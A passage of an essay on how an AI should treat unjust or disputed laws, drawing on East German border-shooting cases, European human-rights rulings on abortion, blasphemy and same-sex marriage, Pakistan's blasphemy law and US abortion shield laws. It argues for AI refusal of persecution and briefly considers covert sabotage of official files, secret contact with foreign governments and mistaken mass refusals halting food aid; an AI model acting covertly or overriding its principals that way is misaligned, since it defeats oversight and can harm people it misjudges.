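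Germany imprisoned Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, who had run East Germany's defence ministry, and Egon Krenz, the last leader of the ruling party before its power collapsed. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were legal at the time. In Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany (2001), the judges unanimously rejected the complaint. They did not need Radbruch's formula, because East Germany's own constitution and statutes protected life and made shooting a last resort. The leaders had built a practice that contradicted those texts, so they could not use it as a defence.

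This reasoning partly avoids Hart's objection, because punishing a breach of the old written law isn't retroactive. But it makes East German law sound more humane than it was. No prosecutor in East Berlin would have charged a guard for shooting Schmidt, and the guards had good reason to think that their superiors' reading of the statute was the law.

The same judges decided the case of an ordinary guard on the same day, with three of the seventeen dissenting. The guard was 20 when he shot a man swimming across the border in 1972. The majority held that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that so flagrantly violated the right to life. An AI agent's position is more like the guard's than a judge's, since it receives instructions and either carries them out or doesn't. It also lacks his best excuse, which was that he risked prison if he disobeyed.

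### A test for an AI

These cases suggest that an AI should rely on the ordinary laws that let people marry, trade, inherit and settle disputes, whoever made them. They also suggest that it should refuse to help anyone carry out flagrant persecution, which means taking away life, liberty, citizenship or livelihood because of who people are or what they believe, or killing people for trying to leave.

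An AI should rely on ordinary law because people need it to coordinate, and they need it as much under a dictator as under a parliament. The ban on helping with persecution also applies whether or not a government was elected. An elected president and Congress supported the internment of Japanese Americans, and an AI asked to draw up the lists of people to intern should have refused.

Afghanistan is a good case for applying the test. The Taliban took power by force in 2021, and only Russia had formally recognised their government by the end of 2025. The Taliban have barred girls from secondary school and women from university.

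| Request | How the test applies | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| A couple in Kabul ask how to register their marriage | Ordinary law | Help |
| A shopkeeper in Herat wants a contract that the local courts will enforce | Ordinary law | Help |
| An official wants software to find girls who attend secret schools | Carrying out persecution | Refuse |
| A girl in one of those schools asks for help with algebra | She is a victim of the persecution | Help, and warn her if she seems unaware of the danger |
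| A woman asks which permits she needs to leave the country | The rules may be unjust, but she wants to escape them | Help her complete the forms |
| A woman in Texas asks an AI agent to order abortion pills | Neither category clearly fits | The test doesn't decide |

The case of the woman who wants to leave shows why the test refers to "carrying out" persecution. Nazi Germany taxed Jewish emigrants heavily, and a family in Vienna in 1938 had to calculate that tax correctly to get out. An AI that refused to help with anything involving an evil law would have left them without help. The AI should let the victims decide whether to make use of the wrongful law's effects, as the German constitution does.

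The test is narrower than the case law in one respect. American judges voided acts that supported a rebellion, and the International Court of Justice told states to avoid dealings that would entrench an illegal occupier, whether or not those dealings persecuted anyone. A mining licence from the South African authorities in Namibia might have helped them stay there without harming anyone in particular. An AI shouldn't decide for itself which governments are illegal occupiers. Where the Security Council or an international court has already made that finding, a developer can reasonably have its AI refuse to draft such a licence while still helping with a birth certificate.

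Most disputed laws fall between the two categories. Few people would consider the Texas ban as ordinary as a land register, and many Texans who voted for the legislators who passed it believe that it protects life. For laws like this, it still matters whether voters had an equal say.

### Whether an AI needs a court's mandate

Judges hold public office, give reasons and can be overruled. A company's AI holds no such office, so it may seem to lack the authority to decide that a government's decree is too wicked to apply.

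An AI would need a mandate to do everything a court does, such as helping to settle who owned aircraft, as English judges did when they refused to recognise the Iraqi decree. But declining to take part in persecution has never required an official position. The Strasbourg judges expected it of a 20-year-old private, and a printer doesn't need a judge's permission to refuse to produce deportation notices. The lack of a mandate does limit how the AI may refuse. It should decline openly. It shouldn't corrupt the official's files while pretending to comply, or secretly contact foreign governments. Those acts would go beyond refusing to take part, and would be very dangerous if the AI had misunderstood the situation.

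Some of the courts' reasons for restraint don't apply to a private company. Cross worried that English courts, as part of the British state, could embarrass the government, but a company that refuses an Afghan ministry mainly embarrasses itself. He also worried that an outsider may not understand why a law exists, which applies to an AI at least as much as to a judge. An AI that sees only one file in a government's system often can't tell whether a list of names is for arrests or vaccinations.

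An AI's refusal can also have a larger effect than one person's. When a guard refused to fire, other guards remained on duty, but a ministry that runs on one company's model could lose its whole workforce at once. That would be welcome if the ministry were hunting schoolgirls, but the model could also mistake a food-aid register for a deportation list and halt food aid, which would be a disaster. Government customers therefore need a quick way to have people at the developer review a refusal.

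### Whether the threshold is too vague

Words like "intolerable", "grave" and "flagrant" leave a lot to the reader's judgment. Five senior judges disagreed about a Nazi decree in 1975, though it is hard to imagine an easier case. Two copies of a chatbot could routinely disagree about much less extreme laws.

The judges in Oppenheimer disagreed less about the threshold for refusing to recognise a law than it seems. None of the five judges defended the decree. Pearson thought that English courts had no power to restore a German citizenship, and Hailsham doubted that pretending the decree had never existed would help its victims. An AI can refuse to help strip someone of citizenship without deciding whether a court could restore it or whether ignoring the decree would help the victims.

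The cases also give a developer fairly concrete signs to look for. The 1941 decree and the apartheid laws named their victims by race, which is why the International Court of Justice saw no need to inquire into the motives for apartheid. Iraq's seizure of the airline followed an annexation that the Security Council had condemned, and the East German shootings violated the state's own published law. A developer could list signs like these, give examples of cases that do and don't show them, and test whether its model applies them consistently. Close cases would remain, as they do when courts apply everyday legal terms like "reasonable" and "negligent".

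The more serious weakness is that persecutors can learn to avoid the signs. The Texas legislators of 1862 hid their purpose in a rule about signatures, and a modern government can write a law against "extremism" that never mentions the minority it plans to detain. An AI that reads only the statute will miss that purpose. It has a better chance if it also looks at the task, because an official who wants people sorted by religion for detention has to ask for that at some point. But a careful official can split the work into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate copy of the model. The developer would have to monitor use of the model to catch this, and may have no access if the government runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

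## Human rights limits on national law: abortion, blasphemy and same-sex marriage

Governments that hold free elections still disagree about abortion, blasphemy and same-sex marriage. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on all three for the states in the European Convention on Human Rights, which now number 46. Unlike Texas, Pakistan, the Emirates and China, those states share a treaty that an outside court can apply to their laws. The court's judges have had to decide how far to trust each country to settle such matters for itself, and an AI developer faces a similar decision with much less authority.

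### The margin of appreciation

The judges call the room they leave to each state the margin of appreciation. In Handyside v United Kingdom (1976), an early and much-quoted case, the Strasbourg judges let stand the English courts' conviction of a publisher whose schoolbook gave frank advice about sex. They reasoned that national authorities have "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries" and can usually tell better than an international court what morality requires there.

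The European Court of Human Rights explained in Fedotova v Russia (2023) that a state's margin is usually narrower when its law affects an important part of a person's existence or identity. The margin is wider when European states disagree about how much an interest matters or how best to protect it, particularly if the question is morally sensitive. Even when the margin is wide, the judges still ask whether the state struck a fair balance, so they are stricter than Thayer's judge, who would uphold any rational choice.

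The European Court of Human Rights can also consider how carefully a legislature examined a law. Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to run an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Britain's margin of appreciation was narrow in principle because the ban restricted debate on a public issue. The court still upheld the ban in 2013, giving "considerable weight" to the scrutiny it had received in Britain. An official committee had reviewed the ban in 1998. After the court ruled against a similar Swiss ban in 2001, a parliamentary human rights committee and the Electoral Commission, among others, considered whether the British ban could still be justified. Parliament then passed it with no votes against, and two British courts examined it in detail.

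The European Court of Human Rights split nine to eight, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. The campaigners had argued that Parliament was a poor judge of this ban because its parties get free broadcasts and benefit from keeping other groups off the air. Dissenting judges asked why a restriction on political speech should be easier to justify because it applies to everyone. Both objections have force. A long debate is good evidence that lawmakers considered the other side, but weaker evidence that they were fair to it. A developer that examines individual laws could reasonably consider the quality of the debate, as long as it remembers that a government can hold hearings on a law it has already decided to pass.

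### Abortion in Ireland

In 2005 three women living in Ireland travelled to England for abortions. One was poor, had a history of alcoholism and had children in care. Another did not feel ready to have a child. The third had had a rare cancer and feared that pregnancy would bring it back. Irish law allowed abortion only to save the woman's life, and an 1861 statute punished other abortions with up to life in prison.

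In A, B and C v Ireland (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that Ireland had not violated the rights of the first two women, A and B. The majority accepted that most European states allowed abortion more broadly than Ireland did. Some 30 of the 47 member states at the time allowed it on request, and about 40 would have allowed it on A's grounds of health and well-being. But European states had no common view of when life begins, and the majority reasoned that a state free to protect the unborn must also have room to balance that protection against the rights of the woman.

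The European Court of Human Rights also relied on the 1983 vote in which a large majority of Irish voters put the protection of the unborn into the constitution. It did not think that a few opinion polls proved a change of mind. The six dissenting judges objected that a European consensus on a human right usually narrows the margin of appreciation decisively. They had a good point, since the majority of judges had found a consensus and then given it little effect.

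The third woman won because a state must make its rule usable, even when it has a wide margin to choose that rule. Ireland's constitution entitled her to an abortion if her life was at risk, but the state had never created a procedure for establishing whether it was. She and her doctor would have risked prison if a court later disagreed with them.

The judges gave weight to the fact that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion and get information about doing so. In Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v Ireland (1992), the court had ruled against Ireland over an injunction that stopped counselling groups from telling women about clinics abroad. Ireland's margin therefore covered its ban on abortions but not its ban on that information. An AI can draw nearly the same line by refusing to arrange a shipment of pills but still providing the facts about them. An AI that hid the existence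 of English clinics from a woman in Dublin would have deferred to Irish law more than the court did.

Ireland's 2018 vote to repeal the ban gives some support to the court's patience, but the delay harmed women. British statistics recorded 4,686 abortions for women from Ireland in 2007 alone. In 2012 Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis in Galway after hospital staff refused to end her pregnancy during a miscarriage. The following year parliament finally passed a law setting out a procedure for cases where a woman's life was at risk.

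### Blasphemy in Austria and Poland

In 1985 the Austrian authorities seized *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film that a cinema club in Innsbruck had planned to show. Van Loon (1995), in *Seizure of "blasphemous" film does not violate Article 10 ECHR*, describes the film's God as infirm, its Jesus as a dim "mummy's boy" and its Virgin Mary as wanton, all conspiring with the Devil. In Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that the seizure did not violate Article 10.

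According to Law and Pluralism's *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria*, the judges held that people should avoid gratuitously offensive attacks on religious feelings that contribute nothing to public debate. Because Europe has no uniform view of religion's place in society, each state has some discretion over when to restrict such attacks. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges were also satisfied that Austria's courts had considered artistic freedom. But nobody had to see the film, and the club had described its contents in advance and barred anyone under 17. The dissenters therefore reasonably doubted that believers needed protection from it.

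E.S. v Austria (2018) concerned a woman who gave seminars on Islam at an institute run by the right-wing Freedom Party, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts. She had suggested that Muhammad was sexually attracted to children, citing his marriage to Aisha. An Austrian court fined her €480. The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation. They accepted the Austrian courts' view that she had made an abusive generalisation without enough factual basis, rather than contributing to a serious debate about child marriage.

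Poland lost a similar case four years later. Dorota Rabczewska, the pop singer Doda, had told an interviewer that she found science more convincing than the Bible, which she attributed to "someone wasted from drinking wine and smoking some weed". Two people complained, and a Warsaw court fined her 5,000 zlotys, about €1,160 (*Case of Rabczewska v. Poland*, 2022). The government argued at the European Court of Human Rights that some 90% of Poles were Catholic and that religion was central to their national identity. Rabczewska won by six votes to one (Cranmer, 2022, *Religion and Article 10 again*). The judges held that the Polish courts had failed to assess the wider context of her remarks, and that she had not made an abusive attack likely to incite religious intolerance.

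Virgili (2022) considers this result inconsistent with E.S. The national courts had reasoned with different degrees of care, which explains some of the inconsistency but not all of it. An insult about drunken authors seems no more useful to public debate than a crude argument about a historical marriage. A developer couldn't draw a reliable list of permitted remarks from these cases.

They are more helpful for the student in Pakistan, who wants the main criticisms of a religious text. Even in the two cases Austria won, the judges distinguished gratuitous insult from serious debate. Scholars' doubts about a text's authorship, history or moral teaching are serious debate, which is protected.

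### Same-sex couples in Austria, Russia and Poland

Schalk and Kopf, two men in Vienna, complained that Austria would not let them marry. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention did not require Austria to allow same-sex marriage. Austria had just introduced registered partnerships, and the judges decided that this was not too late. They saw an "emerging European consensus" on legally recognising same-sex couples, but most states did not yet do so, which left each state some freedom over timing.

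States' freedom to decide whether to recognise same-sex couples shrank as more of them changed their laws. In 2015, when 24 of the 47 Council of Europe member states recognised such couples, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had to do so too. By 2023, 30 states recognised them, 18 of those through marriage. The court then held in Fedotova v Russia, by fourteen votes to three, that every member state must offer same-sex couples adequate recognition and protection. States have more discretion over the form this takes, so they still don't have to offer marriage.

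Russia argued that it was protecting the traditional family and that most Russians disapproved of same-sex relationships. The judges accepted that a state may support traditional families, but said that recognising same-sex couples doesn't prevent a man and a woman from marrying. They did not accept majority disapproval as decisive, because a minority's rights would mean little if they depended on the majority's consent. Russia had also claimed earlier in the case that recognition would harm children, but the court had already rejected similar reasoning when it ruled against Russia's law on "homosexual propaganda".

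This is hard to reconcile with the Irish case, where the majority's moral views counted heavily. The best explanation is that abortion involves a disputed claim to protect someone else, the unborn, whereas recognising a couple takes no rights from anyone. The countries also differed in how freely people could debate the issue, which matters for an AI that looks at how a law was made, although the judges did not rely on it. Irish voters had argued freely about abortion through several referendums, while Russia's majority had never heard a fair debate because the state had restricted one side's speech.

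Critics of Fedotova also have a case. Verfassungsblog's *The many troubles of the Fedotova judgment* (2023) points out that the judgment put outside pressure on states that did not recognise same-sex couples, in a politically sensitive area. Judge Wojtyczek argued in dissent that the court's task is to enforce the commitments states actually made. Counting countries is a further difficulty, because the judges gave weight to what most European governments had decided even though they would not let most Russians decide. If the court had counted governments worldwide, it would have found no similar trend towards recognition.

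The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in November 2025 that a member state must recognise a same-sex marriage that EU citizens lawfully made in another member state while living there. The case involved two Polish men who married in Berlin in 2018. Polish officials refused to enter the marriage in the civil register because Polish law does not let two men marry. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-713/23* (2025), recognising such marriages does not threaten Poland's national identity or public policy, since Poland doesn't have to introduce same-sex marriage itself.

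*Top Polish court orders recognition of foreign same sex marriage* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the registration in March 2026. *Rewriting Marriage After Trojan* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the court went further in May, ruling for couples who lived in Poland and had gone to Germany or Madeira only to marry, and that in one judgment it relied on Strasbourg's case law instead of the EU ruling. The government also adopted new register forms for two husbands or two wives, to take effect on 22 August 2026.

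Registration may not bring all the benefits of marriage. Verfassungsblog's *A Prematurely Hailed Victory* (2026) stresses its limited effects in Poland, which has no recognised union of its own for these couples, and it is unclear whether they can file joint tax returns. An AI advising such a couple should tell them that they can register and that their other rights are uncertain. If it relied only on the Polish constitution's description of marriage as a union of a man and a woman, it would misreport Polish law.

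### The position outside Europe

The main global treaty on these matters is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined. A committee of 18 independent experts monitors it and publishes interpretations called general comments. In General Comment 34 (2011), which the European Court of Human Rights quotes in the Polish singer's case, the committee took a stricter view of blasphemy laws than the Court has. It considers them incompatible with the Covenant unless they target advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. States may not use them to punish criticism of religious leaders or "commentary on religious doctrine and tenets of faith".

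The Pew Research Center counted 79 countries with blasphemy laws in 2019, and broader definitions give more than 90. About 65 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, and in about a dozen the law may allow the death penalty. In Toonen v Australia (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee held that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But in Joslin v New Zealand (2002) it found no right to same-sex marriage, because the Covenant's article on marriage refers to "men and women". Just under 40 countries allow same-sex couples to marry.

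Governments that reject these norms give reasons that deserve an answer. From 1999 Pakistan and other members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states, sponsored UN resolutions against "defamation of religions". A 2005 resolution linked attacks on Islam to the profiling of Muslims after September 2001 and called such defamation a cause of social disharmony. The concern about discrimination was legitimate, but laws against incitement and discrimination address it without protecting a doctrine from criticism. In 2011 the sponsors accepted a compromise that focused on intolerance against people. The dispute continued, and in 2023, after protesters burned copies of the Quran in Scandinavia, Denmark banned the "inappropriate treatment" of religious texts.

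When the UN appointed an expert on discrimination against gay and transgender people in 2016, African governments objected that no treaty mentions sexual orientation. They are right about the wording. The UN committee answers that the Covenant doesn't have to name each group because it protects everyone's privacy and equality. That argument is persuasive against prison sentences but less so for same-sex marriage, because the Covenant does address marriage.

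### Pakistan's section 295-C

Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code sets a penalty of death or life in prison for insulting Muhammad, even indirectly or by innuendo. The text does not mention intent. Parliament passed the section in 1986 under General Zia ul-Haq, who had seized power in 1977. Voters had elected that parliament, but Zia had barred political parties from the election. In 1990 the Federal Shariat Court, an Islamic court that Zia had created, ruled that death was the only permissible penalty. Section 295-B, which Zia introduced in 1982, punishes defiling the Quran with life in prison.

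Parliaments elected since Zia's death have kept the law, and it is popular. But opponents have not been free to press for its repeal. In 2010 Sherry Rehman, a member of the governing party, proposed a bill to remove the law's death penalty. Early in 2011 gunmen killed two prominent critics of the blasphemy laws, the governor of Punjab, Salman Taseer, and the minorities minister, Shahbaz Bhatti. Rehman's party refused to support her bill, which went no further. Parliament's decision to keep section 295-C therefore deserves less deference than a vote after an open debate would, and on Christiano's account even such a vote would not be enough.

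Pakistan has not executed anyone for blasphemy, but its courts impose death sentences, accused people spend years in prison, and mobs and individuals have killed dozens. Online cases have increased sharply. Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights counted 11 people in prison on blasphemy charges in 2020 and 767 in July 2024. In March 2024 a court in Punjab sentenced a 22-year-old student to death over images and videos that prosecutors said he had made to insult Muhammad. It sentenced a 17-year-old to life in prison for sharing them on WhatsApp.

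Some of the accused appear to be victims of entrapment. A Punjab police report in 2024 warned of a group that lured young people into sharing blasphemous material online and then had them charged. In July 2025 a judge in Islamabad ordered the government to set up an inquiry, but other judges of the same court soon suspended the order. An AI should refuse to help officials or private groups search messages for blasphemers, because that would aid persecution.

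### The student's request

A chatbot should report the law accurately to the student if he asks or seems not to know it. It should tell him what sections 295-B and 295-C punish, and that courts have applied them to material on phones and social media. The UN committee's view that such laws are incompatible with the Covenant is useful background, but it won't help him if the police detain him.

More importantly, the chatbot should give a specific warning before it answers. Forwarding the answer, posting it or leaving it where a classmate can photograph it may be far more dangerous than reading it alone. If someone he met online urged him to ask, he should know about the entrapment cases. The chatbot could also offer to discuss the subject in general terms first.

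The case for withholding the criticisms is stronger here than for most forbidden information, because a blasphemy accusation can endanger people who had no say in the student's choice. In August 2023 a mob in the Punjabi town of Jaranwala burned churches and many Christian homes after accusations against two Christian brothers.

Still, the criticisms are ordinary material in universities and libraries elsewhere, and the student may need them for an essay or to make up his own mind. Withholding them from everyone in Pakistan would deprive many people to protect the few who might accidentally endanger themselves. The better default is to answer after the warning, attribute each criticism to the scholars who make it, include believers' replies, and leave out mockery, which reduces the danger without removing any of the ideas. As with a shared account, the chatbot should hold back if the student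 appears to be a child who doesn't understand the risk.

If he instead asks an AI agent to post the criticisms under his name in a public group, it should decline for the safety of his family and neighbours, not out of respect for section 295-C. The post would put them in danger too, and he could not take it back once someone had copied it.

The chatbot shouldn't adopt the law's moral judgment, but it also shouldn't tell him that the criticisms are correct because the UN committee would protect them. Either would confuse the freedom to make an argument with the argument's merits.

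### Human rights as a floor for AI

A developer could use human rights as a floor, following local law unless that would mean helping to violate them. This would partly supply what Thayer's rule lacked outside the United States, a standard that many lawmakers have accepted for themselves. A company that relies on the Covenant can tell Pakistan's government that it is applying Pakistan's own commitment rather than Californian opinion. The company would also have decades of published rulings to work from and, if it accepts that businesses have human rights responsibilities, a standard for judging its own conduct.

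Governments accepted the Covenant to very different degrees. It is least binding on the governments of China and the United Arab Emirates, the two that voters cannot remove.

| Request from | Government's position on the Covenant | Support for a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Ratified in 2010 with broad reservations; withdrew most of them in 2011, including the one on free expression | Strong for answering the student |
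| Texas | The United States ratified in 1992 with reservations and declared that its courts could not apply the main articles directly | Some for information about abortion; disputed for access to it |
| Shanghai | China signed in 1998 but has not ratified | Weak if it depends on consent |
| Dubai | The Emirates have neither signed nor ratified | None if it depends on consent |

A developer can still apply the floor in Shanghai and Dubai, but it can't claim that those governments agreed to it. It would have to argue that people have these rights whether or not their rulers sign treaties. That argument is sound for the most basic rights, and few governments openly defend torture or slavery. It is more open to dispute on the details of free expression, where the developer would be taking a side.

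Even governments that ratified the Covenant did not agree to everything its committee has since concluded. General comments carry weight but do not bind states, and the treaty itself allows some restrictions on speech to protect public order and morals. General Comment 34 also rejects laws that punish opinions about historical facts. China's ban on discussing the killings of 1989 clearly fails that standard, but the laws against Holocaust denial in Germany and France seem to fail it too, although the European Court of Human Rights has largely accepted them. A developer that adopted the general comment in full would therefore override laws passed by elected parliaments as well as laws imposed by dictators.

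The Covenant also leaves open much of the dispute over abortion and marriage. It does not mention abortion, but in 2018 the UN committee interpreted the right to life as requiring access to it where the woman's life or health is at risk, or where continuing the pregnancy would cause her substantial suffering, as after rape. More than 30 governments have signed a declaration, first issued in 2020, that there is no international right to abortion. Neither the UN committee nor the Strasbourg judges require states to let same-sex couples marry. The floor therefore doesn't settle whether an AI should ship pills to Texas, and it doesn't oblige the Emirates to recognise the Dutch couple's marriage.

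Human rights law gives more guidance about information. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive ideas "regardless of frontiers", and the European Court of Human Rights ruling on information about foreign abortion clinics supports the same freedom. A developer could therefore commit its models to explaining laws, medical facts and serious criticism of religion everywhere, with warnings where the user is in danger. It could use a different test for what its agents do on a user's behalf.

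## Abortion and same-sex marriage across US states

A woman in Texas might ask a chatbot for abortion pills. Texas forbids anyone to supply them to her, but New York protects its doctors when they mail them to her. Checking whether voters can remove the lawmakers doesn't help the AI decide which state's law to defer to, because both states elect their legislatures and both legislatures have debated abortion in public.

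### What Dobbs returned to the states

For nearly half a century, Roe v. Wade stopped states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. In Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled Roe and returned abortion to "the people's elected representatives". Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the majority opinion that women could influence state abortion laws by voting, lobbying and running for office.

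The Court left open how far a state's decision reaches beyond its borders. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that a state may not stop its residents from travelling for an abortion. The three dissenters asked whether a state could also ban advertisements for out-of-state abortions or interfere with the mailing of abortion pills, and states have since tried to do both.

By late 2026 about a dozen states, including Texas, banned nearly all abortions. A few others, including Florida and Georgia, banned them from about six weeks of pregnancy. In some states the voters have decided the matter themselves. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports four results from that November:

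- Idaho voters rejected a proposal to lift the state's near-total ban.
- Missouri voters rejected a ban on most abortions and so kept a right to abortion until viability.
- Nevada voters added a similar right to their constitution, in the second of two required votes.
- Virginia voters added a right to reproductive freedom to theirs.

Idaho's abortion ban now has stronger democratic legitimacy than Texas's because Idahoans voted directly on whether to end it and chose not to. Texans can't force such a vote because Texas has no citizens' initiative. Missouri's result is harder to interpret because the same measure would have banned gender-transition treatment for minors. But even a clear referendum result shows only what that state's voters want. Idahoans' decision gives them no authority over doctors in Virginia, where they had no vote.

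### The cases against Margaret Carpenter

According to Texas, Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New Paltz, New York, prescribed abortion pills by telehealth to a woman near Dallas in July 2024. Texas sued, and in February 2025 a Texas court ordered her to pay $113,000 in penalties and fees. It was a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond.

Texas needed New York's help to collect the money. New York had passed a shield law in June 2023 to protect its doctors in this situation, according to Ms. Magazine's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton Foiled in Scheme* (2025). Taylor Bruck, the acting clerk of Ulster County, cited the law when he refused to file the Texas judgment, and Texas took him to court.

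New York judge David Gandin dismissed the case in October 2025. JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor* quotes his finding that Carpenter's work was "the precise type of conduct" the shield law was meant to protect. Texas had argued that the shield law violates the US Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause, which requires states to respect one another's laws and court judgments. Gandin declined to decide that point. The judgment still stands in Texas, but his ruling prevents Texas from using the clerk to collect it in New York.

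Texas has a serious argument, because American courts apply the Full Faith and Credit Clause more strictly to judgments than to statutes. New York doesn't have to apply the Texas abortion ban to a doctor working in New York. But if a Texas court awards a Texan damages for a broken contract, New York courts normally have to enforce the award, even if they would have decided the case differently.

New York's best reply may be the exception in Huntington v. Attrill (1892), where the Supreme Court said that states need not enforce one another's penal laws, meaning laws that punish a wrong against the public rather than compensate an injured person. Carpenter owes her penalty to the state of Texas, not to a patient, so it looks like a punishment. She could also argue that the Texas court never had jurisdiction over her.

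In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted Carpenter, her practice and a Louisiana mother who had allegedly obtained pills for her teenage daughter. Louisiana's governor asked New York to extradite Carpenter, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused. The Constitution requires states to return people who flee from justice, but a doctor who never left New York has not fled from Louisiana. Carpenter is therefore safe from the charge at home, though another state could arrest her if she travelled there. New York's shield law did not protect the mother because she lived in Louisiana.

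Protection from extradition also depends on who holds office. California leaves these decisions to its governor, as Fortiér (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to block such extraditions, according to Henderson (2026) in *At Least 6 Hospitals Have Caved to Trump Shakedown on Trans Kids*.

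### House Bill 7

Texas responded to shield laws with House Bill 7, in force since December 2025. It lets private citizens sue people who make or distribute abortion pills in Texas, or who mail, prescribe or provide them to or from anyone there. Nobody can sue a woman for taking the pills. The minimum award is $100,000. The pregnant woman and her close relatives can keep the full amount, while an unrelated plaintiff keeps a tenth and the rest goes to charity.

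Private suits may have an advantage outside Texas, because a New York court would find it harder to call an award a penalty owed to the state if the money goes to someone with a personal stake in the pregnancy. But a fixed sum of $100,000, awarded without proof of a loss that large, still looks a lot like punishment.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, also sued under the new law. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 he dropped two suits from earlier in the year, one against the doctors Remy Coeytaux and Rebecca Gomperts and one against Debra Lynch, a nurse practitioner in Delaware. Paxton leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, has promised not to sue out-of-state doctors for mailing pills to Texas. Focal News' *Paxton Drops Galveston Lawsuit Against Abortion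 Pill Provider Aid Access* (2026) adds that Paxton ended the suit against the doctors without prejudice, so the state could bring it again.

Johnson's promise doesn't bind private citizens. A Galveston County man is suing Coeytaux under House Bill 7, accusing him of supplying pills to the man's girlfriend. An AI that told a Texan "the state has stopped enforcing this law" would omit the private suits that the law was mainly written to encourage.

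Texas voters elected both the legislators who passed House Bill 7 and the attorney general who won't use it against these doctors, so an AI can't infer a single "will of Texans" from election results. It should treat House Bill 7 as law until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, but tell users who is enforcing it and who isn't.

### The states go to the Supreme Court

On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the Supreme Court for permission to sue New York, Massachusetts and California. The Court usually hears appeals, but it can take a dispute between states directly. This needs five votes, according to Henderson (2026) in *Three States Try Express Lane to Supreme Court Over ‘Shield’ Laws*. The three states also sued nearly 30 providers and a pharmacy in a federal court in Louisiana.

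Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* mainly objects that New York, Massachusetts and California are "overriding democratically enacted laws". It calls the shield laws "swords disguised as shields". According to the filing, they let doctors send pills almost anonymously, bar extradition, stop officials and companies from cooperating with investigators, and protect doctors' licences and insurance. Some also let doctors countersue anyone who sues them. The filing cites about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas, all with pills from outside the state.

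In their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on 30 November, New York, Massachusetts and California argue that other courts can hear the dispute. They also argue that the three states bringing the case haven't shown that particular shield provisions caused the harm they complain of, and that the constitutional claims are wrong in any case. The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

A Louisianan who accepts losing a vote on abortion can fairly object on democratic grounds when people who had no part in the vote undo the result. But elected lawmakers also passed the shield laws, and New York's voters put reproductive rights into their constitution in 2024, so a New Yorker could object just as fairly if Louisiana decided what a doctor may do in New Paltz. An equal say gives each electorate a claim over what happens in its own state. It doesn't settle which state's law governs when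 a doctor writes a prescription in one state and the patient takes the pills in another. Choice-of-law methods also struggle with these cases because both states have a real interest.

Texas forbids people to supply abortion pills, whereas New York allows it but doesn't require it, so an AI agent that declines to send pills to Texas breaks neither law. One objection is that following the stricter law always favours the state that forbids more. This objection is strong if the AI follows the stricter law in everything it does, but much weaker if it does so only when acting for a user in Texas.

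The same agent could also be working for Carpenter's clinic. New York's legislature protects what the clinic does, and Carpenter has no vote in Texas. If the agent refused to schedule her patients because some live in Texas, it would be applying Texas law to a New Yorker in New York. It seems better for the agent to follow the law of the state where its user is, even though an AI might then help at one end of a shipment after refusing at the other. State law already produces similar inconsistencies, since Carpenter owes a judgment in Texas that Texas can't make a New York clerk file.

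### Bigelow and information about other states

American law is much clearer about abortion information than about abortion pills. In 1971 Jeffrey Bigelow, an editor of a weekly newspaper in Charlottesville, Virginia, printed an advertisement for a New York service that arranged abortions. The advertisement said that abortion was now legal in New York and that readers didn't have to live there. Virginia prosecuted him under a statute against encouraging abortion through a publication, and a court fined him $500.

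In Bigelow v. Virginia (1975), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion treated the advertisement as information of public interest, not just a sales pitch. Virginia could regulate abortions within its borders, but it could not control what New York allowed or keep Virginians from hearing about it.

Dobbs may have weakened Bigelow, because Blackmun gave some weight to the advertised service involving a constitutional right, which Dobbs eliminated. But his point about one state's power over another doesn't depend on that right, and more recent courts have reasoned similarly. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled that Alabama could not prosecute groups for helping women travel to states where abortion is legal.

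*Bigelow* applies less well to abortion pills sent by mail. The women who answered the advertisement had to travel to New York, where abortion was lawful, but someone who tells a Texan how to get pills delivered is describing a transaction that Texas forbids within its borders. The First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, and a prosecutor could argue that detailed ordering instructions fall under that exception. A general statement that such services exist is much less likely to fall under it.

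Texas legislators have repeatedly tried to restrict information about abortion pills. A 2023 bill would have required internet providers to block the websites of several abortion-pill services. Senate Bill 2880, which passed the Texas Senate in 2025, would have made it illegal to give out information on how to obtain the pills and exposed online platforms to liability for carrying it. Neither bill became law. House Bill 7 concerns the making and supply of the drugs, and no state law can override the First Amendment.

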